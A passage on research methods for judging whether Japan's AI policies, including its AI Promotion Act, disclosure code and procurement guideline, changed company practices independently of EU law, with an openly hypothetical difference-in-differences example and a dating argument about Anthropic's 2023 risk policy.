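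The best existing evidence that Japan's approach has had an effect of its own is SB Intuitions' promise to answer rights holders' requests under the disclosure code. According to ABEJA and other companies, the EU AI Act contains no equivalent duty, so European law probably doesn't explain the promise. Researchers could look for more such cases by comparing what the same company offers in Japan, the EU and South Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes Japan as the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific region to pass a comprehensive AI law. South Korea was the first, and its law includes fines, which makes it a useful comparison.

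Researchers could compare Japanese companies that sell in Europe with similar companies that sell only at home, looking at practices that Japan and Europe both ask for. If only the exporters started testing their AI for bias, European law would be the likely cause. If both groups changed equally, European law would be an unlikely cause, but the change could still be due to the Business Guidelines, better tools, news of accidents or demands from customers.

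Procurement offers a better test because the government's purchasing guideline affects some companies and not others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of government AI suppliers that test for bias rose from 30% in 2024 to 55% in 2027, while the share among similar companies that don't sell to the government rose from 28% to 40%. The suppliers improved by 25 percentage points and the others by 12, so the purchasing guideline may account for the 13-point difference. This holds only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers could check with data from earlier years. No published survey includes questions that would produce real figures for this comparison.

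These methods need dozens of companies, but only a handful develop the most capable models. To study those companies, researchers would have to reconstruct individual decisions from dated policies, internal documents and interviews. Sometimes dates alone can rule out a cause. Anthropic, for example, published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, a month before the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code, so the finished code cannot have prompted the policy.
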